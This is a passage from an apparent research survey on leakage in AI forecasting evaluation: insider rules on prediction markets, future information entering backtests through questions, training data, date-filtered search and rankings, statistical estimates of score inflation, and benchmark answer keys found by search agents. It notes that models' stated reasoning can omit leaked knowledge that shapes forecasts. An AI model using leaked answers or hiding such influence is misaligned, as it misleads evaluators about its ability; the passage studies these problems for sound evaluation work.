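Exchanges can forbid more than the law does. Crowdfund Insider's *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Issues Advisory on Prediction Markets* notes that Kalshi bans trading by anyone with direct or indirect influence over an outcome. Kalshi therefore doesn't have to prove that the trader deceived anybody. In June 2026 it began scoring each new market for the risk of insider trading or manipulation. Customers must provide employment information before trading in high-risk markets, and Kalshi blocks those it presumes to be insiders.

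*Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (Sweet, 2026) reports Kalshi's statement that its screening stopped at least 100 potential insider trades and that the company referred at least 20 cases to the authorities. These figures don't include insiders whom the screening missed. Customers can also lie about their jobs or pass inside information to a friend who works elsewhere.

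Polymarket's March 2026 rules cover much the same conduct, but they are harder to enforce because its main platform operates outside US jurisdiction and identifies traders by wallet. Mitts and Ofir point out that this gives insiders a reason to prefer Polymarket to Kalshi.

Employers can more easily tell than exchanges who has seen a result. OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and fired an employee for doing so in February. The phrase "personal gain" may not clearly cover play money or leaderboard rankings. A lab that wants its results to serve as fair forecasting questions should have a policy that explicitly covers both, as well as tips to friends, and that also applies to contractors.

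Tournaments usually can't rely on the law or an employer's authority, so they depend on their eligibility terms. The Metaculus ban on employees of the platform and its partners doesn't cover an engineer at a lab that is the subject of a question but isn't a tournament partner. For each question about AI results, the organiser could add a term that excludes anyone who has had access to the unpublished result, anyone who has learned it from such a person, and members of their households. Entrants should have to confirm that they are eligible each time they forecast, because somebody who was eligible in May may have seen the result by June.

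## Keeping future information out of backtests of AI forecasters

Access lists and embargoes protect a result until it is public. Backtests happen after that, when anyone can look up the answer, so the researcher has to make the model forecast as if the answer were not yet available.

Researchers accept this difficulty because they want to know quickly whether a change to their forecasting system helped. Even FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week, takes about two weeks to return results, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). Scores from different weeks are also hard to compare because the questions differ. A backtest gives a score the same day, and researchers can run every version of their system on the same questions.

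Future information can enter a backtest through the choice of questions, the model's training data, the pages a search returns, and their order.

### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher putting this question to a model in 2025. The Queen would have turned 100 in April 2026, so in 2025 the question could have a known answer only if she had died. A model that knows the year of the test can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health. (Since April 2026 the question has been fair in this respect, because a researcher could now confirm either answer.)

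Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and found it in published datasets. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved so soon if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early. In a second dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had all resolved by August 2024. A model that would have answered 50% on these questions without using the leak could improve its average Brier score by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second by using it, though nobody has shown that a model did so.

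The remedy is to keep a question only if the researcher could have confirmed its answer by the day of the backtest, whatever that answer turned out to be. For a question with a deadline, that usually means waiting until the deadline has passed. This rule excludes many long-range questions and is easy to break. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a set of 287 questions with an as-of date of 1 July 2026. All of them had resolved by 17 September, 78 days later, but their deadlines run up to 184 days after the as-of date, so some questions can be in the set only because they resolved early.

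Questions written after the event can also leak their answers, because news outlets report what happened far more often than what didn't. One news-based dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

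A question's wording can also give away the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model write training questions from news articles, and over 40% of the questions they selected initially revealed the answer. A second model rewrote the revealing phrases, and the researchers discarded any question that still contained the answer word for word. FABench avoids some of this leakage by finding pending events in calendars and news from before the as-of date, although the writers of some questions in its first release could see the outcomes.

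Researchers can also bias a test by choosing questions that their evidence answers well. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket contracts and lets models read old Reddit posts, but it includes only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that later won. This removes the markets where the posts strongly supported the losing side, so a model that simply follows the posts will do better in the backtest than it would on new questions.

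### What the model learned in training

Researchers usually test a model on events after its training cutoff so that it won't have seen the outcomes in training. But developers state cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Some developers state no cutoff, and others give one only for the main training text, though the user feedback they add afterwards can be more recent.

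OpenAI gave October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November meeting. The instructions that a developer puts before every conversation can also reveal later events. In Anthropic's chat app, the instructions for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025.

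A model's release date is a safe upper bound on its knowledge, provided that the developer doesn't change the model afterwards and the researcher controls its instructions. The as-of date should therefore be no earlier than the release date. If only the resolution date is later than the release, the model can't have memorised the outcome, but it may know about events after the as-of date that point to it. Chandak and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have no official cutoff and usually gave October 2023 or June 2024 when asked for one. The researchers instead used the models' April 2025 release as the boundary and tested them on events from May to August.

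The rule leaves the fewest usable questions for the newest models, which people most want to test. FABench doesn't follow it. Only one of its ten models came out before 1 July 2026. FABench relies on stated or estimated cutoffs for seven of the others and gives no cutoff for the remaining two, which ran without search. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, has a stated cutoff in June.

Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models appears to know the outcomes, because without search the best of them scored only 55.0 on the Brier Index, where a constant 50% forecast scores 50. A score that low rules out wholesale memorisation, but a few answers could still have leaked, since knowing five answers in a hundred raises the index by only about one point. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, also has the latest stated cutoff, and its lead could come from ability, more recent background knowledge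 or a small leak.

Telling a model to ignore whatever it learned after the as-of date worked only partly when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of their Metaculus questions had resolved before any model's cutoff, and about 275 resolved after every model's cutoff. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have been about equally accurate on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy. It closed 91% on business questions, the best result, and 33% on politics and geopolitics, the worst, perhaps because so much of the training text is about elections and wars.

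The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training, so it wasn't the better forecaster in general. Some of its advantage on the 2024 questions may have come from fresher background news rather than memorised outcomes, and any estimate of how much leakage inflates scores has to separate the two.

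Researchers also can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to detect leaked information, because the outcome can influence the model's probability without appearing in its explanation. Models trained to reason at length produced explanations with no reference to later events 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067).

### Pages that changed after the as-of date

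Many backtests let the model search the web and rely on the search engine's date limit to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this practice in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they retrieved about 100 pages from Google, with the limit set to the day the question opened. They also searched DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. They then used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to grade how much each page revealed about what happened later.

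| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page containing major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The grades are reasonably reliable. The model's grade matched the human grade on 76% of the 134 pages that people also graded (counting the two lowest grades as one), and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

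To see how much such pages help a forecaster, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of Google results for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). In this experiment, clean search results barely improved its score, and nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks.

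The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 overstates the effect of leaks on a typical backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received only the leaking pages, about five per question. If five of 100 search results leak the answer, a forecaster who opens ten at random has a 42% chance of opening at least one of the five. A good searcher might open one more often, because the leaking pages are often the most relevant.

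El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the date limit:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile tests first published in 2017 came up for a question with a November 2021 limit. Its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** A 2016 article about North Korea contained nothing improper, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
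- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update also stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** One question asked whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 with no such war in it, so the answer was No.

Pages have had more time to change when the as-of date is older. For questions from 2021 and 2022, 46% of the pages Google returned contained information from after the as-of date, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

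Checking each page's date a second time doesn't solve the problem, because a page's content can be newer than its date. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for a company, which is old but has a table that runs up to the day someone opens it. Researchers still use date limits alone. *TimeSeek* (2026), which compared ten models on prediction-market questions, names date filtering as its safeguard for web searches, although it came out two months after the first version of the audit.

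### Rankings that reflect later events

Search results can leak later information even if every page is old and unchanged. Google's date limit restricts which pages it returns, but today's ranking system still chooses their order. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. These examples don't prove that later events caused the rankings, but it is hard to see another reason for an article about counting electoral votes to match that date.

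A model that sees search results ranked by a live search engine learns which of many obscure topics turned out to matter. Checking pages one at a time can't catch this leak, because no individual page contains future information. Using a frozen archive doesn't necessarily prevent it. Wang and colleagues point out that BTF-2, a backtest with its own stored pages, sorts results by live Google rank before dropping pages outside its collection. BTF-2's developers acknowledge the possible leak.

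The remedy is to rank documents without using information from after the as-of date. FABench's archive uses BM25, which scores documents by how often they contain the search terms and how rare those terms are. It counts words only in documents from before the as-of date. Search engines that match by meaning often find better results, but their models can learn associations from later text. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older versions of those models.

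### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive of dated documents | The model's memory; biased ranking | The archive lacks pages that nobody collected |
| Model that filters live web pages | The model's memory; biased ranking; subtle edits | Extra computing; some legitimate pages lost |
| Claim-by-claim checking (TimeSPEC) | Knowledge that influences the forecast without appearing in the explanation | Several more rounds of searching and checking per forecast |
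| Model trained only on earlier text | Leaks through search or question selection | A new model for each as-of date |
| Live questions | Insiders; forecasts finished after the outcome is public | Weeks or months of waiting |

A frozen archive is the most dependable protection against changing pages, but the researcher also has to block all other access to the web. *FutureSim* (2026) gives agents about 7.12 million news articles at the start and releases another 244,000 over an 88-day simulation, as the simulation reaches their dates. It also disables web search and the commands that could download a page. If an agent has built-in search, the researcher has to disable that too.

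Filtering by date prevents leaks only if the as-of date is early enough. In Hindcast, the Reddit archive returns only posts from before the as-of date, which is the day before the market closed. If "closed" means the end of trading, some of these posts may already report the result, because Polymarket settles contracts late. Reading the archive improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. That gain is probably too high because of this timing problem and the selection of well-covered markets.

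Archives also have gaps. Reuters and the Associated Press have blocked the project that collects the news archive used by Chandak and colleagues. FABench's archive holds about 20 million news pages, and searching it alone improved models' results about four-fifths as much as searching both the archive and the filtered web. The web added most on questions about technology, health and culture, where a company's or regulator's own page often matters more than news coverage. News archives are therefore poorly suited to questions such as when an AI model will be released.

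FABench filters web pages with a model that reads each one and judges whether its text was public before the as-of date. The model withheld 16% of 302,561 pages, and the reviews cost about $1,200. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found only 14 (0.45%) that it had wrongly let through. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's searches returned about 250 pages per question, including repeats, so at that rate roughly one page with later information would have reached it on each question. Most later information doesn't reveal the answer, but the recheck also can't find mistakes that the reviewing model makes both times.

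Comparing scores gives a better limit on the damage from leaks. No model did more than 1.5 Brier Index points better with the filtered web than with the archive, which predates 1 July. Kimi K3 had the largest difference, equivalent to a Brier score improvement of about 0.012, slightly more than a model would gain from five leaked answers in a hundred. Some or all of that improvement may come from finding more pages rather than from leaks.

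A filter can also remove too much. Chai and colleagues' filter is given both the question and its answer, and it withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was correct. Removing correct predictions and leaving wrong ones makes the test unfairly hard. FABench's reviewer is given neither the question nor the answer, so it can't remove predictions for being correct. Both filters let prediction-market pages through unless someone explicitly excludes them, because an old market price predates the cutoff, but it still lets the model copy the market's forecast.

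Chai and colleagues' filter lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100, compared with unrestricted web access. They report a correlation of 0.92 between filtered backtest scores and live FutureX scores. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests because the 11 data points come from only five systems, three of which they ran three times.

### Checking the forecast claim by claim

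Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check what the model says in support of its forecast. Their system, TimeSPEC, works in five steps:

1. The model searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with an explanation.
2. A supervisor program splits the explanation into single claims and works out when each became public, looking up dates where necessary. It rejects claims that became public after the as-of date.
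3. If it rejected any, the model searches again for earlier evidence and writes a new explanation.
4. The supervisor checks the new claims in the same way.
5. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

To measure leakage, the researchers weight each claim by its Shapley value, which is how much adding the claim changes the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the claims could be added. They calculate the leaked claims' share of the total weight, ignoring signs. If a leaked claim has a weight of 0.3 and two clean claims have 0.1 each, the leaked share is 60%.

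On 1,942 older questions, three models using date-limited search without claim checking had leaked shares of 4.7% to 13.1%, 2.5 to 4.7 times as high as with no search. TimeSPEC cut these shares by 83–89%, to between 0.8% and 1.8%. The models' Brier scores worsened by only 0.003 to 0.015.

Reducing leakage lowered the score much more on a task where hindsight is valuable. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to rank stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, as if it didn't know about the coming pandemic. With date-limited search, the leaked share was 73% and the model scored 0.724, where random ranking would average 0.5. TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share to 12% and the score to 0.613. On US Supreme Court cases, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818, probably because the arguments and precedents are public well before a ruling.

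Zhang and colleagues overstate the stock result when they describe it as what an honest analyst could have produced before the pandemic. The model that makes the final forecast still has knowledge of 2020, and it can give more weight to whichever approved claims support the actual outcome. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this happens, since their models forecast too well even when their explanations showed no apparent leakage. TimeSPEC's own measure of leakage can't detect this weighting because it examines only stated claims.

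### Models without the memory, and questions without an answer

A model trained only on text from before the as-of date can't remember what happened later. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses such models, including versions of one called ChronoGPT, as controls in a study of economic forecasts based on central-bank statements. It found that current models remember outcomes that the controls can't know. However, one small ChronoGPT version had training data that also included the outcomes, and the current models' lead over it disappeared after a correction for the number of tests, so the study leaves open whether large models remember more than small ones.

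Developers would have to train a separate model for every as-of date. A clean score from a small dated model is also weak evidence of how well a leading commercial model forecasts. *TEMPO* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to teach an existing model to reason only from what was known by a given date. The model still contains later knowledge, so researchers should judge this method by whether its forecasts lose their suspicious accuracy, and give little weight to explanations that appear free of later information.

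Combining remedies prevents more leaks than using one alone. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) first applies a date limit, which removes most unsuitable pages with little computation, and then has a model check the text of the remaining pages. *FinForesight* (2026) selects financial questions according to each model's cutoff and audits the retrieved pages, but it says it is unclear whether controlled backtests reliably predict live performance across financial tasks.

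A team can use backtests to choose between versions of its system, then test the final version on live questions. The live test needs a strict deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* ran some of its agents on ForecastBench questions without submitting the forecasts to the leaderboard. It excluded every forecast that an agent finished after the submission deadline, because by then the agent could have searched for the outcome.

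## Estimating how much leakage has inflated a backtest

Even in a carefully built backtest, the model may have learned some outcomes during training. Researchers usually check for this by comparing its scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and they treat worse scores after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that scores can drop without leakage, and they offer two ways to estimate how much of a score comes from leaks.

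### Models that fail the usual check

Zhang and Stadie applied the check to five leading models. For each model, they used only ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so it should not have seen the outcomes. They then compared its Brier score, relative to the crowd's, on the earlier and later halves of those questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the check would have flagged all four.

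The likely cause is that each model knew less about the background to the later questions, while the crowd had kept reading the news. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, apparently because its usable questions covered just March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to questions from those months, no gap was significant, and GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

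This demonstration depends on the stated training cutoffs, which developers don't guarantee. Zhang and Stadie argue that a model trained on later data than its developer stated would still have shown a gap in the shared window. That argument doesn't work for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and can't have memorised anything from March 2026. If its training data ran a few months past the stated cutoff of September 2024, leakage could explain part of its original gap, and the gap would still vanish in the shared window. However, this experiment isn't the only reason to doubt the check.

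### Why more questions don't help

Let *g* be the time between the training cutoff and a question's resolution, negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Write *m*(*g*) for the model's average Brier score on such questions, *m*₀(*g*) for the score it would have had using only legitimate information, and *L*(*g*) for the improvement due to leakage. Then

*m*(*g*) = *m*₀(*g*) − *L*(*g*).

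After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the observed score is the honest score. Before the cutoff, a backtest measures only the difference between the two terms on the right. An observed score of 0.15 could be an honest score of 0.15 with no leakage, or an honest score of 0.22 that leakage lowered by 0.07. In principle, the honest score could be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score. Adding questions makes the estimate of 0.15 more precise but doesn't narrow that range.

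*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argued that once a model has seen the outcomes, its forecasts could reflect either skill or memory. Zhang and Stadie add that recency and leakage change at the same date, so comparing results from before and after that date mixes their effects.

The check is also inconclusive when a model passes it. If the older questions are harder, a model might score 0.20 before the cutoff and 0.15 after it without any leakage, and leakage that lowered the earlier score by 0.05 would make the two equal. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the result can also depend on how the questions are worded. An AI model wrote 1,643 mathematics and physics questions from dated research papers, and the eight models tested did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source, most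 models did worse after their cutoffs, by up to about five percentage points. The models may have seen the older papers in both cases, but remembering a paper's wording helps much more with filling in a blank than with answering the AI-written questions.

Researchers still rely on this check. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) looks for lower scores on newer exams and treats the lack of a drop as evidence against contamination. *LongSocialBench* (2026) compares questions based on old Stack Exchange pages with questions based on Hacker News pages from early 2026, but says this can't rule out contamination. The two sets of pages also differ in much more than date, since they come from different websites.

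### How much a partial leak is worth

Suppose a model would honestly forecast *h* and the outcome is *o*, so its honest Brier score is *b* = (*h* − *o*)². A leak that moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth leaves (1 − *w*)² of that score, as in the earlier example of hints, so it reduces the score by

*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* · *w*(2 − *w*).

For an honest forecast of 30% on an event that happened, *b* is 0.49:

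| Pull toward the truth (*w*) | Forecast | Brier score | Reduction | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.4900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.3969 | 0.0931 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.2401 | 0.2499 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.3675 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.4900 | 100% |

If the forecast without the leak had been 90%, even a complete leak would have improved the score by only 0.01. An auditor who knows only what share of the outcomes leaked to a model therefore can't tell how much the leaks improved its score.

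The formula assumes that leaked information never moves a forecast away from the outcome. More generally, if training on later data shifts a forecast by *d*, the Brier score improves by 2*d*(*o* − *h*) − *d*². When the shift is unrelated to the honest forecast's error (*o* − *h*), the first term averages zero, so the score worsens by *d*² on average, or 0.04 for a shift of 20 percentage points.

Two other studies suggest that harmful shifts are common. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that language models' forecasts strayed from market prices mainly where the models confidently misremembered related facts. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that predict stock returns from past returns, with a separate version trained up to each year's end. For the US market, versions trained on later data were less accurate in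 18 of 20 comparisons. When the training data covered firms worldwide, the typical effect became slightly positive.

These stock models learn numerical patterns and can't store facts such as who won an election, so they are a poor guide to leakage on news questions. Still, they show that exposure to later data doesn't prove that a score is too high. To find out, someone has to measure the effect using information from outside the backtest.

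### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One source of outside information is the training cutoff itself. Honest knowledge should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error there is therefore evidence of leakage. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Here are some invented monthly averages:

| Months from cutoff | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
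|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.190 |

The average score is 0.062 worse after the cutoff than before it, but the score also worsens by 0.004 a month on both sides of the cutoff. A line through the first three points reaches 0.130 at the cutoff, and a line through the last three starts there at 0.180. The jump at the cutoff is therefore 0.050, and the remaining 0.012 of the difference is gradual drift.

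The method needs an accurate date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, estimated when 15 models' memory ended by repeatedly asking them which way the market had moved in a given month. For some models it ended as much as eight months before the developer's stated cutoff. If an analyst compares the 90 days on either side of such a date, neither side contains outcomes the model remembers. The analyst will find no jump, however badly the older questions leaked. (Jia stresses that the boundary depends on the task, so a model might remember elections for longer than market moves.)

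Even with the right date, the jump can understate the leakage. When an event happens in the last weeks before the cutoff, few people have written about it by then, so the model may not have learned the outcome. Other events, such as an election with lopsided polls, are practically decided before the cutoff but resolve after it, so the model can predict them without having seen the outcome.

The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, the analyst has to guess what the score on older questions would have been without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on programming problems. The estimated effect on its success rate ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used. That range is too wide to use as a correction.

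### Comparing with a clean model

The alternative is to find a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes, and to compare how the two models' scores change. This is a difference-in-differences estimate. Again with invented figures:

| | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.130 | 0.190 | 0.060 |
| Clean control | 0.170 | 0.195 | 0.025 |

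The control's change of 0.025 reflects recency and harder questions. The remaining 0.035 is the estimated inflation. Adding it to the tested model's measured score gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.165. If higher scores are better, the analyst subtracts the inflation instead. If the inflation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.065, the adjusted score could be anywhere from 0.135 to 0.195. A jump at the cutoff doesn't by itself justify adjusting the whole score this way.

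The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, since constant differences cancel. But the estimate is valid only if, without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount on the same mix of questions. A weak, old model may have so little relevant background that recency hardly affects its score, in which case the estimate overstates leakage. If the control's score had changed by only 0.005, the estimate would have been 0.055. A control that is unusually sensitive to recency hides leakage.

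*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) checks GPT-4o's currency forecasts against those of GPT-3.5, which has an earlier cutoff. The two models differ greatly in ability, so a divergence between their forecasts would be hard to attribute to leakage. To illustrate this problem, Zhang and Stadie deliberately chose a bad control, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The estimated inflation was 0.055, compared with 0.020 when GPT-5 was the control.

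They recommend choosing the control before seeing the results, by picking the model whose errors are most similar to the tested model's on questions that are clean for both. The analyst can then test whether the gap between the two models drifts over time on clean questions. A stable gap still doesn't prove that the two models would have moved together before the cutoff without leakage.

### A test with planted leaks

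To test whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same general text, mixed with news-style articles about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. The articles stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, so both gained background knowledge but only one gained the answers. For each of 988 questions, the researchers randomly chose whether to include the article 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

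The Brier score did not improve significantly on questions without an article. A single copy of an article improved it by about 0.01, roughly as much as knowing five answers in a hundred in the earlier example, and 64 copies improved it by 0.063.

The formula did less well on hard questions. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by how wrong the copy without answers had been. At 64 copies, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula also predicted a rise, but it predicted a far larger gain for the hardest questions. The pattern disappeared when they sorted by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. From the most certain third to the least certain, the gains were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053, while the formula predicted 0.054, 0.069 and 0.127. The formula is safer as a rough guide to which questions could be badly affected than as a way to calculate a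 correction.

The jump method detected the planted leak. The copy with answers had a jump of 0.052 in April 2026, compared with 0.012 for the other copy, but the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. Much of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, which made the model favour No in general. This bias barely hurt scores on the older questions but worsened the later scores, which enlarged the jump.

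The usual before-and-after check did just as well here, with a gap of 0.053 for the copy with answers and 0.001 for the copy without. The extra background knowledge evidently didn't create the misleading pattern seen in the five leading models, so the experiment doesn't test whether the jump method works when that pattern is present.

### Results for leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in four commercial and open models at each model's own stated cutoff, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. They found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. They separately compared Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3 with GPT-5. All five had positive before-and-after gaps, but only MiniMax-M3's was significant. After adjustment, none of the five had significant positive leakage.

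These tests could have missed large leaks. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect had to be at least 0.053 to 0.111 in the first set of tests, depending on the model, and 0.046 to 0.098 in the second. In the earlier example of 100 questions with an honest forecast of 70%, a gain of 0.046 would take about 22 leaked answers, and far smaller leaks can reorder a leaderboard.

The Qwen3.5 result has another weakness. The model's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the researchers drew their dividing line at July 2025. Both sides of that line probably fall within the model's training data, and leakage equally strong on both sides would cancel out. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, the drift test couldn't rule out a mismatch with GPT-5 that hides leakage.

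A more sensitive comparison did flag GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the events, so those forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. Relative to them, GPT-5.5's backtest score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

Only 60 of the questions in that comparison resolved before the cutoff. The same method produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no model had a cutoff, including a significant one of 0.030 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The December jump is larger than any of these, so leakage is the most likely explanation, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The experiment with planted leaks also suggests that the average gain per question could be well below 0.078.

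The method also worked on a benchmark of dated programming problems with known contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had excess success rates of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points just before their own cutoffs. The Claude result became marginal once the researchers accounted for the problems' difficulty.

### Paraphrases and recall questions

Other methods check for signs of memory without estimating how much it improved the score. One is to ask the model the same question in several wordings, average the answers, and check whether the averaged forecasts look underconfident. Suppose the forecast would be 30% without a leak, and the leak moves it halfway to the truth. The forecast becomes 65% when the event happens and 15% when it doesn't. Events forecast at 65% then happen every time, which makes the forecasts look underconfident.

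If the honest forecasts are well calibrated, the covariance between the forecast *f* and its remaining error *o* − *f* is *w*(1 − *w*) times the average of *h*(1 − *h*). The covariance is zero without a leak, but also when the model has memorised the answer completely. Overconfidence, which is common in language models, can make it negative and hide a leak. Zhang and Stadie tried two ways of correcting for overconfidence in Qwen3.5. Only one gave a significant result, so they treat these paraphrase probes only as a supplementary warning.

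Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test a model's recall by giving it only a company's name and a date and asking whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama 3.3 put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. They then test whether the model's forecasts from news headlines are more accurate where its recall is stronger. In their data, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about a third.

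This test needs neither a control model nor an exact cutoff, but it has a version of the recency problem. Models recall heavily covered events best, and headlines about those events may also be easier to interpret without remembering the outcome. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappears after the cutoff, but by then recall is close to zero for almost every company, which leaves little variation for testing this alternative explanation.

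Jia's audit hides or changes the date instead. It gives a model economic data from a particular month and compares its market outlook with and without the date. All six of the 2026 models tested gave gloomier outlooks for crisis months, such as those of late 2008, when the date was included. When Jia attached a false date to the data, the outlook tended to be gloomier if that date fell in a crisis. An audit of a mid-priced commercial model cost $19 to $30, so it is a cheap first test before paying for a full backtest.

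## Keeping benchmark answers from the models being tested

The outcomes in a backtest are public events, so a researcher can't take them out of circulation. A benchmark's answer key is a file, and its owner can at least try to keep that file away from the models. The answers can still reach the models or their developers in four ways:

- A public copy of the questions and answers enters a model's training data.
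- A model with web access finds the questions or answers during the test, which is search-time contamination.
- Whoever built the test leaves a solution on the test machine, where the model can open it.
- A developer sees the questions, the answers or its own private scores early, and uses them to prepare or choose the model it enters.

A benchmark released after a model can't be in that model's training data, but the model may still be able to look up the answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contamination through training from contamination through search. On training, it cites GSM1k, whose newly written school arithmetic problems gave evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families. Zhang and Stadie found similar evidence using programming problems with known dates.

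### Answer keys on Hugging Face

Han and his co-authors at the data company Scale AI tested how often search agents find the answer key. In May and June 2025, they gave three of Perplexity's agents questions from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered the GPQA questions four times.

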